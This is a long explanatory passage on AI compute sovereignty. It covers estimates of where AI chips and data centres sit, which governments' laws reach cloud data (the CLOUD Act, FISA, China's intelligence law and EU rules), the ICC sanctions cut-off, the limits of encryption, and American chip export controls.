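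Both studies have the serious weakness that a region with a hundred accelerators counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. Providers keep chip numbers highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would supply any. The experts agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The earlier study also left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

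Comparing the two counts also does not give a reliable trend. The EU's total rose from 11 regions to 27, but the later study added three European providers. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s, and all three are missing from the later list. The providers may have withdrawn the old chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them as AI hardware. The OECD now collects similar data automatically from the providers' systems and breaks regions down into smaller zones, but it still cannot tell how many chips a zone contains.

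### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked beyond the large clouds to study who operates data centres outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects, worth $360 billion in total, in 123 of them. The projects include ordinary data centres, supercomputers and national clouds, some still at the planning stage. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024.

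The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. They then read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports that came up, and recorded who funded, built, supplied and ran each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it. Because hardly any project published its number of chips, they used the reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

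| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including projects in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects in the data, but those projects accounted for almost half of the investment. On average, an American-run project was about four times as large as the others. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, those run by American companies accounted for 56% of the investment. American companies were involved in 93% of AI investment as operators, owners, funders or hardware suppliers.

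Projects accounting for 36% of the money have no identified operator, so the American share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them has an American operator, to 84%, if all of them do. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is 75% (48 out of 64). Applying that figure to the total would assume that the unidentified projects resemble the others, and there is little reason to think they do. A project run by Amazon or Microsoft usually comes with an announcement that names the company, whereas a small domestic operator may never appear in the international press. On the other hand, many of the unidentified projects may be plans for which nobody had yet chosen an operator, and those could still go to an American firm.

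The domestic share has an equally wide range. Domestic companies certainly ran projects worth 11% of the investment, or around 15% counting Chinese companies' projects in China. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share at about 53%, but this figure appears to combine American operators with all Chinese ones, including those in China. Chinese companies' projects outside China make up only 1% of the investment, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

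American and Chinese operators seldom invested in the same country. Twenty-six countries had investment with American operators but not Chinese ones, and eight, including Ghana, Senegal and Bangladesh, had investment with Chinese operators but not American ones. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. Malaysia is not among them, although Huynh describes it as a host to both Amazon and Alibaba. The press reports may have omitted one of the two companies or given no value for its investment.

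Missing prices could seriously distort the investment shares. Foreign operators from countries other than the United States and China ran 12% of the projects, which is more than 90 of them, yet their share of the investment rounds to zero. They include France's Orange and Kenya's Africa Data Centres, which are among the companies that appear most often in the data. Their projects must have cost something, but many probably never published a price and so added nothing to the investment totals. Large American companies tend to announce their investments, often in billions of dollars. The range of 48% to 84% allows for unknown operators but not for unknown prices, so the real American share could be below 48%.

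Spending is also an inconsistent measure of computing capacity. Land and labour cost more in Norway than in Kenya, and big buyers get discounts on chips. A billion dollars spent on ordinary servers in 2016 bought far less AI computing than the same sum spent on accelerators in 2024. Some projects will never deliver any computing. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of all projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia.

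The word "operator" also covers different degrees of control. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. Such a landlord can cut the power but, unlike a cloud company, usually can't get into the customer's computers. The researchers checked by hand that each company acted as an operator, though under their definition running the building is enough.

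Because of these gaps, the study cannot show how much of a government's own computing is under foreign control. A ministry would learn more about that from its contracts. The study does support the rougher conclusion that, outside the United States, a large part of the money in big data centres, and probably most of the money in AI data centres, goes to sites that American companies run.

### Why estimates of the American share differ

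The best-known figures for the American share of the world's computing range from 54% to 75%. They measure different things, and each is correct for what it measures.

The lower figure comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*. Synergy, a market research firm, added up the electrical capacity available to computers in hyperscale companies' large data centres at the end of 2024, and found 54% of it in the United States and about 15% each in Europe and China. Synergy uses "hyperscale" more broadly than this reference does, for some twenty large internet companies. The total isn't a measure of AI computing, because it includes machines that run online shops, social networks and games. It also leaves out everyone else's data centres. Synergy's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* put hyperscale companies' share of the world's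 data centre capacity at 48% at the end of 2025. If 54% of that share is in the United States, it amounts to about 26% of the world total. Synergy's 54% figure doesn't cover the location of the capacity that other organisations hold.

Epoch AI counted only clusters of AI chips and added up their computing performance. By this measure, the United States had about three-quarters of the total in May 2025, and China had 15%. Part of the gap between 54% and 75% arises because AI chips are more concentrated in the United States than computers in general. Some of the rest comes from the unit of measurement, since Synergy's total counts a megawatt of old servers the same as a megawatt of new accelerators, which do vastly more AI work. Epoch AI's figure depends on which clusters its researchers know about, and owners have reasons to hide some of them, especially in China.

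For *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI instead tracked AI chips through customs records and added the chips that China makes for itself. It estimated that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new deliveries rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the release by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If both Chinese figures are right, the average AI chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere, so counting chips alone would make China's share of computing power look nearly twice as large as it is.

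Customs records miss smuggled chips or attribute them to the wrong country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled chips would be roughly 4% of it. Even if the customs data missed all of them, the American lead would remain very large.

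Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share includes their machines outside the United States and excludes those of other American owners. It is close to the 72% figure for territory only by coincidence.

| American share | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
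| 20% | Public cloud regions with accelerators, nine providers | 2025 study | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 54% | Electrical capacity of hyperscale data centres, for all uses | End of 2024 | Synergy Research Group |
| 71% | AI compute that five American companies own anywhere | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 72% | AI compute delivered to the United States since 2022 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| About 75% | Performance of known AI clusters in the United States | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
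| 76% | Capacity in the United States or with an American operator abroad | 2024 to 2025 | Richardson and colleagues |

The 20% in the table comes from the Oxford count of 26 regions out of 132. It shows reasonably well where customers can find a public cloud with accelerators, but it is a poor guide to how much computing takes place there.

Writers often quote such figures without saying what they measure. CSET writes that the United States "controls 75% of global AI compute" and puts China's share at 15%. Those numbers match Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which measure where clusters are located. A foreign company may own a cluster in Texas, and a customer in Japan may be using it. The 75% also leaves out machines that American companies control in Ireland and Malaysia.

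Richardson and colleagues tried to include American-run machines abroad. They started with Synergy's 54% for the United States and added the American-run share, 48%, of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. This estimates how much computing the American government could claim some legal authority over, because the machines are in the country or an American company runs them. The calculation treats Synergy's figure as if it covered all the world's computing and applies the 48% to every foreign data centre, including those in China, where American operators are rare and public data is scarce.

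Newer data allows a rough correction for AI alone. According to Epoch AI's customs figures, 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, leaving 18% elsewhere. If American companies run 56% of that remainder, as they do for AI investment in the 775-project study, they add about 10 percentage points, for a total of 82%. If they also run all the AI projects without an identified operator, the total is about 87%. Missing prices still affect both estimates, which also combine chips delivered up to 2026 with projects announced by 2024. But they suggest that the 76% is more likely too low than too high for AI.

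Within countries, data centres also cluster in a few places. Northern Virginia and the Beijing area alone have 17% of the world's hyperscale capacity, and 15 of the 20 largest locations are in the United States, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Local opposition and access to electricity increasingly affect where companies build. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped down the ranking over two years because of local constraints, while capacity in Texas grew by 71% in one year. Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia are also growing fast.

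Host governments, and sometimes local councils, have the most influence before construction starts, while they can still refuse a site or a grid connection. Once the data centre is running, the operator largely controls it day to day. The operator's home government may then also have a legal claim, but Richardson and colleagues point out that the claim's practical effect depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

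## Which country's law applies to a data centre and the data in it?

If the country hosting a data centre and the operator's home country give the operator conflicting orders, the operator has to disobey one country, and it will tend to disobey the one that can harm it less.

### The grounds for a claim

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce law in a particular case. Richardson and colleagues take the main grounds for it from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an American legal guide. The most familiar ground is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens inside its borders. A state can also claim authority over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its borders. Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The protective principle covers acts by foreigners abroad that threaten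 a state's security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency.

All of these can apply to a single server. The health ministry's country has a territorial claim to the machine that runs the assistant, and the United States has a nationality claim because the cloud company is American. If a private clinic used the assistant to treat patients in an EU country by video, EU data protection law would apply because of the effect on people there. If a country suspected one of those patients of spying on it, it could invoke the protective principle to demand the patient's record.

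It is easier for a state to claim jurisdiction than to enforce it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. American agents therefore have no right to enter the ministry's data centre and remove a disk. But they may not need to, because an American court can order the cloud company's managers to retrieve the data remotely and fine the company if they refuse. This makes a company's nationality an unusually strong ground for jurisdiction in cloud computing.

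### The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft could use a computer in the United States to fetch the emails, so no search would take place in Ireland. Two lower-court judges agreed with the government, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law before the court ruled.

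The CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March 2018, requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old case as moot.

"Control" is the broadest of the three terms. A company can control data it doesn't hold if it has the legal right or the practical ability to get it, for example by instructing a subsidiary. An American parent therefore usually controls the data its Irish subsidiary stores. This is less clear if the subsidiary's rules and technical systems prevent it from obeying the parent, and a court would have to look at how the two companies actually work together. The Act can also apply to European providers that do enough business in the United States.

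The CLOUD Act does not allow American agencies to search foreign data at will, as Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, stressed to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). To get the content of a customer's files, investigators need a judge to find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a specific crime. Intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies. They do this under procedures that a special court approves each year, without a warrant for each target. A provider may find it much harder to defend its record on Section 702 than on the CLOUD Act.

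A provider can ask a court to cancel or change a CLOUD Act order within 14 days. It must believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that obeying would risk breaking the law of a qualifying foreign country. A country qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The judge then weighs the interests of both governments, the customer's ties to each country and the importance of the evidence. Providers can still object on behalf of customers in other countries under the older doctrine of comity, by which courts take account of foreign states' laws, but judges have more discretion to reject those objections.

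The United Kingdom's agreement has been in force since October 2022 and Australia's since January 2024. In serious criminal cases, they let investigators in one country order data directly from companies in the other, without asking its government to collect the evidence. Under the British agreement, British investigators cannot target Americans or anyone in the United States, and American investigators cannot target people in Britain. But the American government can still serve an ordinary warrant on an American company, so the agreement gives Britain less protection than it seems to. Britain has gained a lot of evidence through the agreement. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that British authorities had sent more than 20,000 requests in about two years, compared with 63 from the American side.

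Other governments make similar claims. In September 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring France's OVHcloud to give data from servers in France, Britain and Australia to Canadian police. The EU's e-evidence regulation lets a judicial authority in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored.

### China's intelligence law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a broader duty than the CLOUD Act. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help. The law doesn't mention servers abroad, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Huawei has relied on a Chinese law firm's opinion that the government cannot use the law to make the company plant back doors in foreign networks. Critics reply that a Chinese company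 would have no independent court in which to prove this. Richardson and colleagues describe both China and the United States as states whose companies must provide data to the government wherever they store it.

American and Chinese law make similar claims on companies, but companies have a better chance of resisting in the United States. Microsoft fought the US government in public for more than four years and won in the appeals court, and no comparable Chinese case is known. A ministry therefore has less evidence for judging the risk of hiring Alibaba than of hiring Amazon. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

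### European rules that pull the other way

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, courts and companies in the EU may recognise a foreign order for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad still apply, but lawyers disagree about how much they allow. A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

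Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds a similar rule for non-personal data, such as measurements from a factory or a power grid. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational steps to prevent foreign governments from getting this data in ways that conflict with EU law. If no international agreement covers a foreign order, a provider may comply only if the order is specific and proportionate and a court in that country can review the provider's objections.

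These rules don't cancel an American warrant. A provider could face penalties in New York for refusing to hand over a file and a fine in Dublin for handing it over. An agreement under the CLOUD Act might remove much of this conflict. The EU opened talks on one in 2019 but still had none at the end of 2025.

A separate dispute concerns the data that European companies routinely send to the United States. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, the arrangement that covered most of this data, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court found in *Schrems II* that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the European Commission, but they had to check whether the receiving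 country's law would undermine the protections in those contracts.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced the Privacy Shield in July 2023. It relies on an order by President Biden that limited surveillance and set up a special court for European complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025. The judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023, so their ruling did not cover later changes to the board that oversees surveillance programmes. President Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, still treated the framework as valid. But the Commission acknowledged that the framework "does not remove sovereignty concerns",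 partly because it covers transfers of data and not whether a service will keep running.

### Microsoft under oath

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). Carniaux said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval (PPC Land, *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*). ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux also told the senators that this had never happened.

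Newspapers across Europe reported the answer as an admission, although it added nothing to what the CLOUD Act had established in 2018. The answer mattered mainly because Microsoft had been assuring European customers that their data would stay in Europe, and many had taken this to mean that only European authorities could obtain it.

Latombe chaired the inquiry where de Bilbao testified in May 2026 alongside representatives of Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Assemblée nationale records that its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether the companies would be legally required to hand over French data once a judge had upheld an American order. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft would challenge the order and might be technically unable to obey it, and eventually offered to answer in writing. The AWS representative said the situation had never arisen. Google's Frédéric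 Geraud de Lescazes said his company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain took Microsoft's and AWS's answers as a yes. That seems right, since an American company that has exhausted its appeals cannot lawfully refuse an order it is able to carry out.

### The prosecutor's email

A government can also stop a service through its authority over the company that provides it. In February 2025, after the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump authorised sanctions against the court's staff. The first target was its prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British citizen. Later that month, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that American companies such as Microsoft, a key supplier to the court, risked severe civil and criminal penalties for serving anyone on the sanctions list.

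In May, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) answered that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

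The two accounts are compatible. The court kept its Microsoft services while Khan, one of its officials, lost his, and Microsoft's statement left open who had disconnected him. In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that it was the court's decision, because the ICC can switch its own users on and off (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft later asked to correct this evidence, so it is weak evidence of who made the decision. But the sanctions were the reason for the disconnection whoever made the decision, and neither the court's location in the Netherlands nor Khan's nationality protected him.

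The United States later sanctioned several of the court's judges, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou. At the May 2026 hearing, Latombe asked whether Guillou could open a Gmail account even as a private individual, and Google's representative confirmed that he could not. The court had already decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025).

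Changing to a European supplier may not be enough. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had also stopped serving the court. If the report is accurate, a company outside the United States gave up a customer in its own country for fear of American sanctions. The fear would be rational because foreign companies that help a sanctions target can be sanctioned too, and few technology firms can do without American banks, software and customers.

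On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court, a step that AFP's *US sanctions* (2026) said threatened to cripple its operations. Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) says the court and its supporters have six months to respond to an American ultimatum. But the Russian state news agency Sputnik, citing the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that also on 9 October the US Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026). If this is right, the court can use American software only with permission from the government that is trying to stop its work.

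### What encryption can protect

Encryption scrambles data so that it can be read only with a secret number called a key. If the health ministry keeps the key on its own equipment, the cloud company stores only scrambled patient records. The company can then obey an American order by handing over the records in scrambled form, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require it to be able to decrypt them.

This works well for an archive but not for a model. To summarise a record, a model turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights. Encryption hides the patterns these calculations depend on, so running them on encrypted text produces nonsense. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculations on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for large models. The cloud company's machine must therefore decrypt the record first. The readable text stays in memory while the model works, and some providers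 also keep copies of requests for a time to check for abuse.

Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts whatever leaves it, with keys that the machine's operator cannot normally read. Before the ministry sends a record, its system requests a signed description of the software in the protected area from the processor. The system checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the description with the version the ministry has approved. It releases the key to the patient's data only if both checks pass. Nvidia has offered confidential computing for AI since the H100.

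The ministry then no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff, but it still has to trust the chip maker, which is normally American, and whoever wrote the software inside the protected area. It also has to assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from such systems with a device that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator has. AWS told the French inquiry that its Nitro system prevents its operators from seeing customers' data. That may well be true, but AWS designs Nitro, so customers have to trust AWS or its auditors.

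Governments can also press providers to give them access to encrypted data. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption for new British users in February 2025, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered the company to provide such access. Encryption that prevents a provider from reading data may therefore remain available only as long as governments allow it.

None of these methods prevents a cut-off, because a company can close a customer's account without reading the customer's data. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services after *The Guardian* reported on how they were being used. The company said it had never looked at the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records. Microsoft acted under its own policies, but it could have done the same if a government had ordered it to.

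The strongest protection against a cut-off is an installation with no connection to the supplier. Microsoft's Azure Local can run this way on machines that the customer buys and keeps in its own building, and Google sells a similar system. However, the customer still needs security updates, spare parts and new models, and Milward told the British MPs that Azure Local can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload".

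| Arrangement | Can the provider read stored records? | Can it read a request while the model runs? | Can it stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the country, provider holds the keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer holds the keys | No | Usually | Yes |
| Customer holds the keys, with confidential computing | No | Only by defeating the protection | Yes |
| Disconnected installation | Not remotely | Not remotely | Not at once, but it can withhold updates |

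### How often governments use these powers

Providers report few cases of giving foreign customers' data to the American authorities. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never given them data from a European public administration, and mentioned one case involving a private company in the past three years. AWS said that no request had led it to give the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. For comparison, Google receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers about 80% of them.

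Latombe doubted that the American figures could be so exact, since some orders are secret. Google's representative said American law allows the company to publish only a broad range, from 0 to 500, for its FISA orders. AWS said its count included secret requests, but outsiders cannot check this. The companies' figures also concern business and government customers. American agencies reported about 290,000 targets under Section 702 in 2024, so they use these powers a great deal, though mostly to follow particular people and groups.

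The risk that an American agency will read an ordinary hospital's records is probably small, and much smaller than the risk from criminal hackers. A foreign ministry or a defence company is a more likely target and has good reason to keep its most sensitive work off foreign clouds.

Cut-offs are rarer still, and the companies argue they will stay rare. De Bilbao called it "suicidal" for a company with so much invested in Europe to switch off its customers there. AWS promises customers of its separate European cloud 12 months' notice before it ends a service, and cites a Dutch justice ministry study that found a forced interruption unlikely. These are good reasons to think the companies don't want to cut anyone off, but weaker evidence of what they would do under a direct order, such as the one in June 2026 that made an American developer withdraw two models.

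A cut-off could also affect every clinic on the same day, whereas an order for data usually concerns one customer or suspect. Three foreign companies hold over 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to European Commission figures. The health ministry in the example would probably benefit more from a tested fallback than from another layer of encryption.

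## How much control do the countries that make AI chips keep?

If the health ministry ran its assistant on its own machines, no cloud company could close its account. But the ministry would still need AI chips, which no country can make alone.

### Who makes what

An accelerator depends on work in at least half a dozen countries.

| Step | What it involves | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing up the circuits with specialised software | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US), using software from Synopsys and Cadence (US) and Siemens (Germany) |
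| Lithography machines | Building the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), with German mirrors and lasers |
| Other chipmaking machines | Building the machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Fabrication | Running the factory that turns silicon wafers into chips | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) |
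| Memory | Stacking fast memory chips that feed data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Joining processor and memory in one unit | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Minerals | Refining gallium, germanium and rare earths | Mainly Chinese companies |

The minerals matter mostly indirectly. Rare-earth magnets move the wafers inside chipmaking machines, for example, and some data centre power supplies contain gallium.

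The United States leads in chip design and sells many of the chipmaking machines, but no American company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and most fabrication still happens in Taiwan. In October 2025 TSMC's factory in Arizona produced its first wafer for Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Weymouth argues that even powerful states need partners, because computing capacity, talent, energy and capital are spread around the world.

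A country needs to control every step of production to make an accelerator on its own, but it can obstruct other countries by controlling just one. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. Most of the company's chips were finished in China, so when China then blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, carmakers ran short of parts. In November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

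Smaller chipmaking states have seldom used this power on their own. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended them within days. Taiwan relies on American weapons and ASML relies on American parts, so both have good reason not to go against Washington.

### Watching and blocking

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can gain power from a central position in global networks. These networks tend to form around a few hubs because people gain from using the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

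Farrell and Newman's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman stress that a state can use a hub this way only if it has the laws and agencies to do so.

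CSET applies their term to countries that depend on American or Chinese computing power, and names chips, cloud services and models as American chokepoints. The theory fits chips less well than payments. A bank loses SWIFT's service as soon as SWIFT disconnects it, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery. The chip's maker also normally cannot see where it ends up.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A neocloud in Jakarta would then have to let a foreign government check on its chips as a condition of buying them.

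### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a British company designs an accelerator, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells it to a Malaysian-owned data centre. No American company takes part in the sale, but the British company still has to work through several steps.

1. It compares the chip with the performance limits in the American regulations. An accelerator suited to training large models will exceed them.
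2. It checks how TSMC made the chip. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is. Every leading chip factory uses American machines, so this test is almost always met.
3. It looks at the destination. The rule for advanced chips once covered only some countries, but it now covers the whole world, so the chip is subject to American export law.
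4. It works out whether this sale needs a licence, which depends on the country, the buyer's headquarters and the intended use. A sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre has needed one since 19 November 2026.
5. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export regulator in the US Commerce Department. If it sells without a licence, it risks fines and the loss of American technology.

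TSMC has a strong reason to comply, since it could not run its factories for long without American machines and spare parts. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule against Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Taiwan's government had not ordered it to.

The rule works less well when the manufacturer doesn't know who the real customer is. In October 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC had supplied a matching chip to another Chinese company, Sophgo, and then stopped supplying Sophgo.

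In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the approach to chipmaking machines. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. American officials needed those two governments' cooperation and had spent years negotiating for it.

### The rule that never took effect

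In its final days, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide limits on AI exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen allies could buy chips fairly freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could not. The roughly 120 countries in between each had a basic allowance equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although approved companies could exceed it. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so the rule divided the EU's single market.

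Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to JD Supra. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

The United States meanwhile both loosened and tightened its chip policy towards China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips for China, so officials would now consider each application on its merits. In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered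 Entities* (2026) explains, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from other owners.

### Licences for rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and for years afterward it did not regulate cloud rentals, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exception by regulating the chips instead of the service.

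A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. A data centre owner in Norway that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need American permission to sign a contract with a Chinese customer. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

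The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about four years to train the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. The chips allowed under the threshold are therefore enough to run models for many customers but not to train a leading one.

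A Chinese developer might try to stay below the threshold by renting smaller groups of chips in several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and replicate data as a single unit. It is unclear whether this covers sites that train separately and average their results only every few hundred steps. Regulators would also struggle to detect this if each site belonged to a different company.

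The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters need no licence if the exporters file the required reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Host governments are also under pressure, because the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

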